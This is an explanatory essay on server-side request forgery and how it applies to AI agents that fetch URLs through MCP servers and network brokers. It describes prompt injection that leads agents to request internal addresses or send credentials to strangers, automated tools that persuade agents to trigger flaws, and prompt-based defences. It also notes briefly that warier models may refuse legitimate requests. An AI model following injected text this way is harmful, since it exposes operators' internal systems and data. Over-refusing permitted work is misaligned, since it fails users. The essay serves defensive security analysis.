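# What the history of server-side request forgery teaches about brokering network access for AI agents

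## Server-side request forgery and the role of a broker

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw in web software that lets an outsider decide where a server sends a request. Because the request comes from the server, sometimes with the server's credentials attached, it can reach machines that the outsider cannot contact directly. Security researchers have described the flaw publicly since 2008, and operators have since learned a good deal about which fixes work. Anyone who runs an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop and acts through tools, now faces the same problem, because agents often fetch web addresses that nobody chose in advance. Many operators therefore put a broker between the agent and the network. The broker is a separate component that approves, makes or refuses requests on the agent's behalf.

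### A picture from a URL

Some websites let users add a profile picture by typing its URL, and the site's server fetches the file and displays it. MDN's *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, explains the flaw with a feature of this kind. A user could instead type the address of a page on the company's intranet. The server can open that page even though the user can't from outside, so unless the server's code checks where the address leads, it fetches the page and sends the contents to the user.

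MITRE's *CWE-918*, the entry for SSRF in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a server that retrieves whatever a URL points to without making sure that the request goes to the expected destination. It can be hard to define which destinations are expected. A developer can list them if the program only connects to two partner companies. But if the program must let users import a picture from anywhere on the web, the developer has to describe the forbidden destinations instead.

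Features that fetch a user's URL are common. *Uses and Abuses of Server-Side Requests*, by Pellegrino, Catakoglu and colleagues, lists link previews on social networks, calendars that import other calendars, and office suites that pull online pictures into documents. Moving this work to the user's browser is often impractical, because browsers restrict how one site's code may read another site's data, and the user's machine would have to download each file and then upload it again. The team tested 68 popular web applications that accept URLs and found weaknesses in at least 52. That count includes problems other than SSRF, such as services that could amplify a flood of traffic against a third party, but it suggests that developers had adopted server-side fetching well before they understood its risks.

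### What the server can reach

An internal address is a network address that works only from inside a machine or a private network. A company's firewall keeps outsiders away from these addresses, but its web server is inside the firewall because it has to talk to databases and other internal systems. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)* (2026), a chapter from a University of Wisconsin–Madison computer-security course, gives two reasons why the server's position is so useful to an attacker. Internal services may not require a password, because their owners assumed that no outsider could connect; the chapter's example is an internal database with authentication turned off. When a service does require proof of identity, the server may supply it automatically with each request.

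The server's own machine is a target too. Some programs accept connections only from the computer they run on, and a forged request can reach them because it comes from that computer. Some fetching code also accepts addresses that point to files on the server's disk. In a cloud, the machine can usually reach a metadata service that provides temporary credentials. Attackers used this route in the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One.

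How much an outsider gains depends partly on whether the server passes the reply back. In the profile-picture example it does, and the outsider reads it. In blind SSRF the server makes the request but does not pass the reply back. PortSwigger's *Blind SSRF vulnerabilities*, a training page from a maker of security-testing software, describes the impact as often lower because the outsider cannot easily retrieve data, though in some situations a blind flaw can still let the outsider run code on the server.

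"Blind" requests also vary in how much they reveal. MDN points out that a status code, or the time a request takes, can reveal something about the target, and Pellegrino and colleagues note that error messages can too, by explaining why a machine did not answer. With enough of these hints, an outsider can work out which internal machines exist and which services they run. A request that changes something, such as a setting or a record, does its damage even if nobody reads the reply.

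### The confused deputy

SSRF belongs to an older family of faults. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output. Staff later extended the compiler to record statistics about its own use in a file in that directory, so they gave it a licence to write to any file there. The directory also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held a licence for the directory, and the billing information was lost.

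Hardy could not find a line of code to blame. If the compiler had refused to write into other directories, it would have blocked users who had good reasons to ask for that. Refusing the system directory would have blocked users with legitimate access to it, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only the billing file would have left the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct until the compiler received its licence.

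Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user who ran it and some from the company, and it had no means of stating which of the two it was using when it opened a file. A deputy in this sense is a program that acts for others with real authority of its own, and it is confused when someone who lacks that authority gets the benefit of it. The parts correspond closely to those of SSRF:

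| Hardy's compiler | The profile-picture feature |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The web server |
| A user who runs the compiler | A visitor who types a URL |
| The file name for debugging output | The URL of the picture |
| The licence to write in the system directory | The server's network position and credentials |
| The billing file | An internal page or service |
| The operating system, which looks only at the compiler's licence | The internal service, which looks only at where the request came from |

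The same picture-fetching code may be harmless on an isolated machine but dangerous once it is moved to a network full of unprotected services.

Tymshare first let the compiler "switch hats", so that it could open a file on the user's authority. The request for the billing file would then have failed. This worked until other programs needed more than two hats. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output hands the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to hand over. An ordinary URL names a destination but doesn't show whether the person who typed it may go there. Many SSRF fixes have therefore been checks on names, the kind of fix Hardy had considered and given up on.

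MITRE's catalogue classifies SSRF as a type of *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, a weakness in which a product passes on a request without preserving its original source, and so appears to be the source itself.

### From conference talks to the standard lists

The usual citation for the first public description of server-side request forgery is a talk at ShmooCon, an American hacker conference. In *Web Portals, Gateway To Information Or A Hole In Our Perimeter Defenses*, Heiland (2008) explored how an outsider could use the functions of a portal, a site that gathers material from many places onto one page, to query systems behind the firewall.

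The subject drew wider attention in July 2012, when Alexander Polyakov of the security firm ERPScan spoke at Black Hat USA about business software from SAP. Companies often left these systems unpatched and relied on firewalls to protect them. According to Dark Reading's *Hiding SAP Attacks In Plain Sight* (2012), Polyakov showed that a single request from the internet could take over a system that was supposed to be out of reach. That November, Riyaz Walikar described much the same flaw under another name, Cross Site Port Attack. In slides for Black Hat Abu Dhabi, Walikar credited both predecessors and noted that OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, did not yet mention the problem. *SSRF pwns*, a 2013 conference talk by Golovko and Vorontsov, lists Walikar's work as a rediscovery. MITRE submitted its own entry, CWE-918, on 17 February 2013 and released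 it four days later.

OWASP's best-known publication, the Top 10, periodically lists the most serious risks to web applications. The edition that van der Stock, Glas and colleagues (2021) released on 24 September 2021 gave SSRF its own category, in tenth place. OWASP's *A10:2021* (2021) explains that SSRF was included because practitioners ranked it first in a survey, although the flaw appeared in only 2.72% of the applications tested for it, a relatively low rate. OWASP judged that the flaw was becoming more common because so many applications now fetch URLs for their users, and more severe because of cloud services and more complex architectures. It also hoped that a later edition could fold SSRF into a larger category.

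The 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10 moved SSRF into Broken Access Control, the category in first place. SecurityWeek's *Two New Web Application Risk Categories Added to OWASP Top 10* (2025) reported the change when the near-final draft came out, and OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) confirms it. OWASP gives an average rate of 3.73% for Broken Access Control, but the figure covers 40 kinds of weakness and doesn't show whether SSRF has grown since 2021. OWASP's general reason for the regrouping was that it preferred root causes to symptoms. Hardy would probably have agreed with the placement, since he traced the problem to whose authority a program was using. However, a developer who reads only the ten headings will no longer see SSRF.

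MITRE, meanwhile, has kept the separate entry and revised it as recently as October 2026. MITRE now lists the weakness as "often prevalent" in AI and machine-learning products and its prevalence in web servers as undetermined. One example in the entry is a toolkit for running language models. The toolkit fetched images from arbitrary URLs, and attackers used it in April 2026 to scan for open ports, the numbered entry points where a machine's services listen.

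### The stages of one fetch

Fetching a URL looks like a single act, but it takes several steps, and SSRF repairs have failed at most of them.

1. **Choose the URL.** A user types it, a program assembles it, or a model writes it.
2. **Parse it.** Software splits the text into a scheme (which protocol to use), a host name, a port and a path.
3. **Resolve the name.** The domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, supplies a numerical network address for the host name.
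4. **Connect.** The client opens a connection to that numerical address.
5. **Follow redirects.** The remote server may reply with a redirect, which tells the client to request a different URL. A client that complies goes back to parsing, this time with an address that the remote server chose.
6. **Attach credentials.** The client adds cookies, passwords or access tokens, often without any decision by the person who asked for the page.
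7. **Return the reply.** The contents go back to whoever asked, in full, in part or not at all.

The order is slightly idealised. Credentials go out with each request, including the first, so a fetch with two redirects can send them three times.

A check can use only the information available at its own stage. Code that inspects the URL as text does not yet have the IP address, and a firewall that has the address usually cannot identify which user caused the request. OWASP's 2021 advice therefore covers the whole request sequence. It recommends allowing only listed schemes, ports and destinations, disabling redirects, and not passing raw responses to clients. It also warns that a hostname may resolve to a different address between the check and the connection. At the network layer, it recommends firewall rules that block all but essential internal traffic.

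### Agents and the case for a broker

A language model on its own produces text. Without tools, it can suggest a list of steps, but the user has to carry them out by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). In an agent, the model can request actions through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that names an action and its arguments, such as "fetch" and a URL. An ordinary program performs the action and returns the result to the model, which uses it to decide on the next call.

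Many agents reach tools and data sources through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Separate programs, called MCP servers, provide the tools and data. The AI company Anthropic released MCP openly in November 2024 and donated it about a year later to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry consortium (SiliconANGLE, *Biggest ever MCP update brings metadata, cybersecurity enhancements*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026.

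An MCP server that accepts a URL and fetches it repeats the design of the profile-picture feature. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) cites public reports of SSRF in two such servers, one that fetches pages and one that controls a browser. The document is one person's draft, which was never adopted as a standard and lapsed in December 2026. According to the draft, a tool call's arguments come from a model, and whoever influences what the model reads can influence them, but the server treats them as if an authorised program had sent and vetted them.

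The usual way to do this is prompt injection, in which a model reads text in some material and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. A database can keep commands and data strictly apart, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy". Based on how current models work, he thinks it likely that no one will ever remove the weakness completely, whereas a better design could fix Hardy's compiler.

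Giving a model of this kind a tool that fetches any URL creates a new route to SSRF. MITRE already lists a case in which prompt injection made a service retrieve data from an address the attacker chose. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, sorts threats to MCP systems into new ones and older ones that AI amplifies. SSRF through an agent has elements of both, because the fetch goes through the same stages as before but a new kind of party chooses the URL.

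If the model will sometimes follow the wrong instructions, the limits on its actions have to come from outside it. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code with fixed rules, over attempts to keep every malicious text away from the model. Syed likewise calls for limits on egress, the traffic that leaves a system, and wants the operating system or container to enforce them independently of the application's own checks. A broker is one place to put such rules. It can hold an allowlist of permitted destinations or a blocklist of refused ones, and it applies them however persuasive the text on a web page was. The broker is also a deputy, because it uses its own network access for an agent whose requests may originate with a stranger.

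### An agent that compares prices

Suppose a company buys cardboard boxes from several suppliers, and an employee asks an agent to visit the suppliers' websites and report who is cheapest this week. The agent runs on a virtual machine in the company's cloud account. The machine's network connects to the suppliers' sites and to internal addresses: a stock database, an administration page that requires no password, and the cloud's metadata service. The employee has given the agent a spreadsheet of the prices the company pays now, which any of the suppliers would like to see. One supplier shows its trade prices only to customers who log in, so the broker holds a password for that site.

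The employee has named the suppliers but not the pages, so the model has to find the right product, follow links and perhaps open a supplier's price list hosted on another company's servers. The model writes each URL into a tool call. The broker decides whether to fetch it, makes the connection, handles redirects, adds the password where it belongs and returns the page to the model.

The outsider here could be a supplier or anyone else who can put text on a supplier's page, such as a customer who leaves a review. The outsider starts out blind because the replies go to the model instead. But what the model has read, including the spreadsheet, stays in its context as it writes more URLs.

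## Who chooses the address

Web software fetched addresses that its developers had not chosen long before anyone connected a language model to it. Link previews and picture imports do this, and so do webhooks, where a customer gives a service a URL and the service sends a message there whenever an event such as a payment occurs. The server may keep making that request for years after anyone last looked at the address. With document converters, the URL can be inside the file. A program that turns a web page into a PDF has to fetch the pictures the page refers to, and the person who uploads the page may never have seen those references. Pellegrino and colleagues published their tests of such features in 2016.

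The developer of a feature that fetches URLs can usually point to where the URL enters the code. This is harder with an agent. The client, meaning the user's browser or app, may send a URL along with the conversation. The model may also write one because of instructions on a web page, or write the wrong one by mistake. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

### The client supplies it

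Pydantic AI is a Python library for building agents. A chat application built on it may send the server the earlier conversation with each new message, and that conversation can include files as URLs for the server to download. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026), an advisory in a public database of flaws in open-source software, the library's download function did not check that the URL led to a public internet address. If an application accepted message history from outside users, any of them could make its server request an internal address. Applications that fetched only their own developers' URLs were safe. The advisory rates the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10.

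The library downloaded different kinds of attachment depending on which company's model the application used. It downloaded audio and documents for OpenAI's chat models, and almost everything for Google's. A developer could therefore introduce the vulnerability by switching models, without changing any code that handles URLs.

Version 1.56.0 fixed the vulnerability. The library now refuses private addresses unless the developer explicitly allows them, always refuses cloud metadata addresses, and accepts only HTTP and HTTPS. It also looks up the host name before connecting and checks every redirect.

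In September, *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reported almost the same flaw in a kit that adds AI features to websites built with Laravel, a PHP framework. Two adapters that connect the kit to chat interfaces fetched files from URLs supplied by the client without validating the URLs. The server then passed the response to the model as an attachment, so the outsider might be able to read its contents in the model's answer. The Laravel team fixed the adapters in the next release with much the same checks as Pydantic AI's.

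The Laravel advisory gave its flaw a severity of only 5.3, although both advisories warn of requests to metadata services and private networks. Severity scores involve considerable judgement and are a poor guide to which product is safer. When Barnes wrote, the Laravel flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability, so scanners that rely on CVE numbers might have missed it.

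One of the Laravel adapters was for AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces. Pydantic AI's AG-UI adapter had the same exposure. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in another vulnerability database, includes a further case from September 2026 in the AG-UI project's own code. The page lists 6,723 vulnerabilities under SSRF, most of which presumably have nothing to do with agents.

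This is ordinary SSRF. The outsider picks the URL, and a conventional program fetches it before the model has read the file, so the model can't prevent the request by being cautious. The fetch also involves no tool call, so a broker that inspects only tool calls would miss it. To catch it, the broker has to inspect all of the machine's outbound traffic.

### The model picks it after reading hostile text

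Markdownify is an MCP server that converts web pages and other material to Markdown, a plain-text format that models read easily. Versions before 1.0.0 were vulnerable to SSRF through prompt injection. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025), an attacker could write a prompt that would trigger the server's URL-fetching tools once the agent's software read it.

In the price-comparison example, a customer's review on a supplier's page might give the address of the company's internal stock database as the place to find current prices. The employee has done nothing unusual. The model writes that address into a normal tool call, and the broker receives the request from the agent it is meant to serve.

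A web form passes on whatever the user typed, but a model may refuse or pass on something else, so an attacker has to persuade it. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scans MCP servers for flaws and then tries to prove each one by talking an agent into triggering it. Agents often replaced suspicious values with harmless ones before calling the tool. The program used each failure as feedback for its next attempt, and it succeeded after five and eight rounds in the two cases that the paper follows closely.

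One case involved file paths and the other system commands, so neither was SSRF. The program could also watch the tool calls and the inside of the server, which outsiders can rarely do. It presented its text to the agent as the user's message, whereas text planted on a supplier's page would have to compete with the real user's request. Still, the two cases suggest that an agent's reluctance may only delay a persistent attacker.

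Whether a URL-fetching tool has a flaw can depend on who you assume chooses the address. Researchers at BlueRock, a security company, found that Microsoft's MarkItDown MCP server, another converter, would fetch any address, including internal ones. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* quotes Microsoft's reply that this created no significant risk for customers, because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in a way its designers never intended. That is a reasonable answer if the user picks the URL, since people who run a converter on their own machine gain little by attacking themselves. It is much less convincing if the model picks the URL from something it has read, because then the user hasn't deliberately misused the feature.

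### The model gets it wrong

A model writes a URL the way it writes anything else, by predicting text that fits. It can copy a link it has just read. Without one, it may produce a plausible address, such as a company's name followed by ".com", that belongs to somebody else or to nobody. A prompt injection filter can't catch this because no attacker or hostile text is involved at this point.

An attacker who notices that models tend to produce a certain unregistered address can later register it and wait for an agent to visit. Suppose the price-comparison agent guesses the address of a supplier's login page and lands on a stranger's site. A broker that adds the supplier's password whenever the agent asks for it would send the password to the stranger. Tying the password to the supplier's real host name prevents this, because the broker would then send the stranger only a request for a page.

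Models also alter addresses that people give them. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, the URL contained something other than the usual project number, and the agent replaced it with an ordinary number before calling the tool. The change happened to block an attack, but the same behavior could also turn a correct, odd-looking address into a wrong one.

Rules against internal addresses do little to keep an agent from the wrong site, because that site is usually public. An allowlist works better. The employee has named the suppliers, so the broker can refuse an address that merely resembles one of theirs. But nobody can write an allowlist in advance for an agent whose job is to search the open web.

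### Five servers with the same flaw

The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who signed the lapsed MCP draft as Syed, has reported SSRF in MCP servers to Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate DINUM, and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. All five have fixed it, according to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026). The servers took a URL, a path or an endpoint from an agent and used it to build a request without checking where the address led.

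Google has also published an advisory, for a flaw in its MCP Toolbox for Databases (CVE-2026-14540, severity 8.0) that affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. The toolbox's web client neither restricted redirects nor checked the IP addresses it connected to. An outsider who controlled only the path, the part of a URL after the host name, could craft it to send a request to another machine inside or outside the network. A developer might easily assume that control of the path isn't enough to change the destination. Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding.

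JPMorgan's case is more informative about causes. The bank's open-source repository includes a documentation search server with two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, but the other fetched any URL the caller supplied. By Mohiuddin's account, the bank had adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched the caller's URL. Somebody evidently saw the risk but added a check to only one of the tools. This is a practical argument for a broker, because one check on a route that both tools had to use would have covered both.

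The addresses in the remaining cases came from varied sources. Weaviate's fix limits the endpoint settings in one module to Google's own hosts. DINUM's server, which gives agents access to France's open-data platform, fetched URLs supplied by data providers. Mohiuddin also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

In May 2026 Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural. If so, teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five reports fit that prediction and are good evidence that the flaw recurs, but they cannot show how often. Mohiuddin made all five while looking for this flaw, and calculating a rate would also require the number of servers Mohiuddin examined and found sound.

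Calling the flaw "structural" is easier to defend if it means that MCP leaves each developer to think of the check alone, and some will forget. As Syed's draft observes, the MCP specification defines no binding security requirements. The evidence is against the broader claim that MCP itself produces the flaw. Pydantic AI and the Laravel kit had it in code that downloads chat attachments, ordinary web applications had it years earlier, and the project that JPMorgan started from had avoided it.

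Large security departments do not seem to prevent this. Besides the disputed MarkItDown case, Microsoft had to fix CVE-2026-26118, a flaw in its Azure MCP Server Tools with a severity score of 8.8, in March 2026. According to Blueinfy's *SSRF in Azure MCP Server Tools* (2026), the flaw let an attacker with few privileges make the server send requests to addresses the attacker chose. Companies such as Microsoft and Google have known about SSRF for well over a decade, so ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

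### How common the flaw is

According to securityhorror's blog post *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), BlueRock scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and found that 36.7% were "potentially vulnerable" to SSRF. The post's next sentence omits "potentially" and gives the total as more than 2,500 vulnerable servers. Petri describes the study without the percentage. Neither account explains what the scan counted as vulnerable. If it looked for tools that accept any URL, the total includes servers on isolated machines with nothing internal to reach and servers whose owners want them to fetch any URL.

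Other researchers have tried harder to separate suspected vulnerabilities from proven ones. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, describes an AI-led search of more than 19,000 repositories, the online folders in which developers publish code. A follow-up, TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, matched the search results to listings in public directories of MCP servers. Sun and colleagues ran the largest scan, using VIPER-MCP.

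| Scan | What it covered | What it reported | Evidence for each flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueRock, as reported by securityhorror | More than 7,000 servers | 36.7% potentially vulnerable to SSRF | Not explained |
| TrendAI | 9,695 servers | 4,982 issues in 2,259 servers; 422 issues were SSRF | AI-led search with some manual checks |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 suspected flaws of all kinds | 93 exploitable flaws | Manual review |
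| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | 106 new flaws of three kinds, including SSRF | A traced attack through an agent |

Oliveira and Fiser's experience is a reason to be cautious about automated counts in general. Their first agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second pass, with the same model and instructions to discard doubtful cases, kept more than 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 of these to an agent built on a different model, which kept 438. Human reviewers confirmed 93 of the 438, about 4% of the sample. In more than half of the 438, the agent had ignored the context, for example by flagging a way to write to a database when the server already allowed such writes elsewhere. The true share may be above 4%, because nobody reviewed the cases that the last agent discarded.

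The same researchers estimate that 600 to 1,650 repositories contain exploitable flaws, with a central figure near 770. They get that figure by applying the 4% to 19,000 repositories, but the 4% is a share of suspected flaws, not repositories. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 suspected flaws from which the sample came gives about 600 real ones. The number of affected repositories would be lower, because some contain several flaws.

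TrendAI describes the issues in its 2,259 servers as confirmed, but they come from the earlier search, and people had checked only a sample of its results. The 422 SSRF findings are therefore better treated as candidates. Even if all of them were real and each were in a different server, SSRF would affect about 4.4% of the servers in the study, far below BlueRock's 36.7%.

VIPER-MCP's result is lower again, at one flaw for every 376 repositories. Only nine entries in the paper's list of assigned CVE numbers involve SSRF. The standard of proof was high, although the paper describes it in two ways. The design section counts a flaw once an attacker's data reaches the dangerous function, while the evaluation also requires an observable effect. Either way, the total is a minimum, because the program handles only three programming languages and can't test a server that depends on outside services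 it can't access. In a trial on 130 servers with known flaws, it missed ten, all because they contained kinds of flaw it doesn't look for. The trial offers only limited reassurance about SSRF, because VIPER-MCP had itself discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 servers.

Two other papers touch on how common SSRF is, but neither gives a rate. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists SSRF among the common web flaws that MCP servers inherit, but it is a survey of attacks and defences and reports no scan. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Three were SSRF and 27 were command injection, in which an outsider gets a server to run system commands. These counts reflect only what people happened to report. The paper is more useful on repairs, finding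 that developers took 37.3 days on average to fix a flaw and that four of 41 repairs left the flaw exploitable.

None of these figures is a confirmed rate of SSRF across MCP servers. An operator may not need one, because the danger depends largely on where the server runs.

### Whether the model can check the address

The model writes the tool call, but instructing it to leave out bad addresses does not stop an attacker who can call the server directly. Microsoft used such an instruction in the MCP server for its Learn documentation site, writing in one tool's description that the URL had to be a valid documentation link on microsoft.com. Tenable, a security company, found that the server did not enforce the rule, so a remote attacker without an account could send it a request naming any host and did not need to persuade a model.

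Shi and colleagues propose a defence, SPELLSMITH, that deliberately relies on tool descriptions. It suits servers whose code an operator can't inspect or would rather not change. SPELLSMITH reads a tool's name, description and parameters, estimates what could go wrong, and rewrites the description to identify the sensitive operation, the parameters an outsider might control, the likely types of flaw and the requests the model should refuse. The model must also check, before making a call, whether the call fits the user's request and whether its arguments look dangerous. Of 1,856 tools the team examined, only 7% had any security guidance in their descriptions.

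The team tested SPELLSMITH with 792 hostile prompts aimed at 130 tools. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The prompts covered five types of flaw, including SSRF, and the main results combine all five. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Warning in the tool's description | Model does not reconsider | Model reconsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
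| General warning | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong type of flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning chosen by SPELLSMITH | 6.69% | 0.04% |

Most of the improvement comes from making the model reconsider. Oddly, the wrong warning worked better than a general one and nearly as well as the right one, which suggests that much of the effect comes from making the model warier overall. A warier model may also refuse legitimate requests, which these percentages don't measure. A model that refused every call would score zero, the best possible result. Anyone running the price-comparison agent would also want to know how many legitimate pages it now declined to open.

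An attack with a low success rate can still succeed if it is repeated enough times. If each attempt had an independent 0.04% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be 1 − 0.9996^1000, or about 33%. Real attempts are not independent. A prompt that has failed once will often fail again, while an attacker who learns from failures, as VIPER-MCP does, may have a higher chance of success. But a broker that correctly blocks a range of addresses will block it on every attempt.

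Like any other check on the text of a URL, the model's judgement comes before the name lookup, so it can miss an innocent-looking name that leads to an internal machine. But a model can often use the task to identify unnecessary requests, which a firewall cannot do. For example, comparing the price of boxes never requires the company's administration page. The model's judgement is therefore a useful addition to fixed rules. A later section describes an experiment that compares instructions in a prompt with rules on the network. When the client supplies the URL, as in the Pydantic AI and Laravel cases, the model's judgement comes too late because the server has already made the request.

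## Checking the address as written

When a tool call reaches the broker, the broker has only the text of a URL to go on. Checking that text takes almost no time, and many developers do no further checks. The broker must find the part of the URL that names the host, then see whether that host is on a list. Developers have repeatedly got both of these seemingly easy steps wrong, including in a well-known coding agent.

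### The parts of a URL

Suppose the price-comparison agent wants the trade prices of a supplier that owns the domain boxes.example. Its URL could contain these parts, in this order:

| Part | In this request | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | https | Selects the protocol |
| Login | Absent, as in most URLs | Gives a user name and password for the host |
| Host | prices.boxes.example | Names the machine to contact |
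| Port | 443, usually left out | Selects a service on that machine |
| Path | /trade/list | Identifies the page |
| Query | size=large | Adds details for the page |

The host is the most important part of the address for the broker to check. Control over a host name is determined from right to left, so whoever owns boxes.example controls every name that ends in .boxes.example, and nobody else can create one. The beginning of a name doesn't show who controls it, because the owner of any domain can put almost any words in front of that domain.

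A sound text check therefore extracts the host, converts it to a standard form (capital letters make no difference in host names, for instance) and compares the whole host with each entry on the list. Subdomains need an explicit rule. In Nette's *SSRF Protection*, the documentation for a checker in a PHP framework, a wildcard entry for a domain covers subdomains at any depth but not the bare domain, so a developer who wants both has to list both.

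text/plain's *Guidelines for URL Storage and Comparison* (2026), written with security software such as Microsoft's SmartScreen in mind, warns against treating URLs as plain strings. Developers may be tempted to skip the extraction and check only whether the text begins with an approved address, since this works on every URL they are likely to try.

### Two advisories from February 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kept a list of trusted sites, such as Python's documentation, that its web-fetching tool could contact without asking the user. According to the advisory reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-vhw5-3g5m-8ggf* (2026), the code tested only whether a domain began with a trusted name. An outsider could have registered a different domain that passed the test, and the agent might then have sent private data to it without asking the user.

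The advisory rates the flaw 7.1 out of 10. Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111, and users with automatic updates already had the fix when the advisory came out on 3 February. NVD's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, the record in the US government's vulnerability database, links to Anthropic's advisory and classifies the flaw as an open redirect, a weakness that sends users to an untrusted site. The label is reasonable because the danger was a stranger's public website, not an internal machine, but anyone who searches these databases for SSRF in agents will miss the case.

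An advisory for webpack, a tool that packs a website's many code files into a few, followed two days later. An experimental feature lets webpack download some of that code from the web during the build, and a setting lists the permitted addresses. NVD's *CVE-2025-68458 Detail* describes a check that compared the start of the URL's raw text with the list. A URL that used the login part could match an approved address as text, even though webpack would contact a different host after parsing it. The build machine could then send requests to internal services, and webpack would treat the responses as source code and include them in the finished site.

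OSV's *CVE-2025-68458* (2026) rates this flaw's severity at only 3.7. It affects only projects that turned on the experimental feature, in versions from 5.49.0 until the fix in 5.104.1. The score may understate the risk on a machine where a coding agent works. An agent that starts a build triggers these downloads without writing a URL in any tool call, so a broker that inspects only tool calls misses them, as it does the chat attachments. GitLab's *CVE-2025-68157* (2026) covers a related flaw in how the same feature handled redirects, which a later section discusses.

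The two mistakes look alike but need different fixes. Webpack had to compare the parsed URL instead of the raw text. Parsing alone would not have helped Claude Code, because even a correctly extracted host name can pass a test that checks only its beginning.

### Why two programs disagree about one URL

Even a developer who knows this and uses a proper parser may let a bad request through. The checker parses the URL, finds an approved host and passes the original text to the program that fetches pages. That program parses the text again with its own code and finds a different host. Each program has followed its own rules, and neither reports an error.

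Parser disagreements usually begin with something unusual in the URL, such as a misplaced character. One parser may treat the character as the end of the host, another may treat it as part of the host, and a third may reject the URL. Ordinary URLs rarely expose these differences, so tests that use only ordinary URLs rarely find them.

The standards leave room for parsers to disagree about a URL. Snyk's *URL confusion vulnerabilities in the wild* (2022) dates the first definition of URLs to 1994. Two standards now compete, one from the Internet Engineering Task Force and one from WHATWG, a group led by browser makers. *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a paper on finding disagreements between parsers, points out that many programs try to follow both or still follow an obsolete one. In *My URL isn’t your URL* (2016), on daniel.haxx.se, Daniel Stenberg, the author of the download tool curl, described some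 servers that were sending redirects whose URLs had the wrong number of slashes. Some browsers accepted these URLs, while curl and many other tools did not, and curl's developers had to decide whether to accept them too.

In *A New Era of SSRF*, a talk at Black Hat USA on 27 July 2017, Orange Tsai gave the best-known demonstration that outsiders could exploit such differences. Tsai had built a fuzzer, a program that feeds large numbers of odd inputs to other software and watches for unexpected results. According to Black Hat's abstract (2017), it helped uncover many previously unknown flaws in the built-in libraries of six programming languages (Python, PHP, Perl, Ruby, Java and JavaScript) and in the download tools Wget and cURL. The flaws could also affect large applications built on these libraries, including WordPress, which then ran 27% of the web, and GitHub. Tsai traced the flaws to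 inconsistency between the code that parses a URL and the code that requests it. The talk does not show how often a given pair of programs disagrees.

Five years later, Reynolds (2022) measured the disagreement more systematically in *URL location ambiguity*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois. Reynolds compared more than a dozen parsers, sorted their differences into nine kinds, and used these to build "equivocal URLs", which different programs read differently. According to the summary in *PickleFuzzer*, a conference paper from the same work had tested fifteen parsers and grouped the discrepancies into seven pitfalls. These counts don't show what share of real URLs parsers read differently. That share is presumably tiny, but an outsider who wants a disagreement needs only one such URL.

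Reynolds's main example resembles a broker's situation. Some security tools check whether a URL is malicious before a browser opens it. If the tool and the browser use different parsers, the tool may check one site while the browser opens another.

People also read URLs unreliably. Reynolds found that the methods people use to work out who is behind a URL fail on complex ones. If an agent shows its user a long, unfamiliar URL to approve, the user may also pick out the wrong host. Showing only the host that the broker will contact would be safer.

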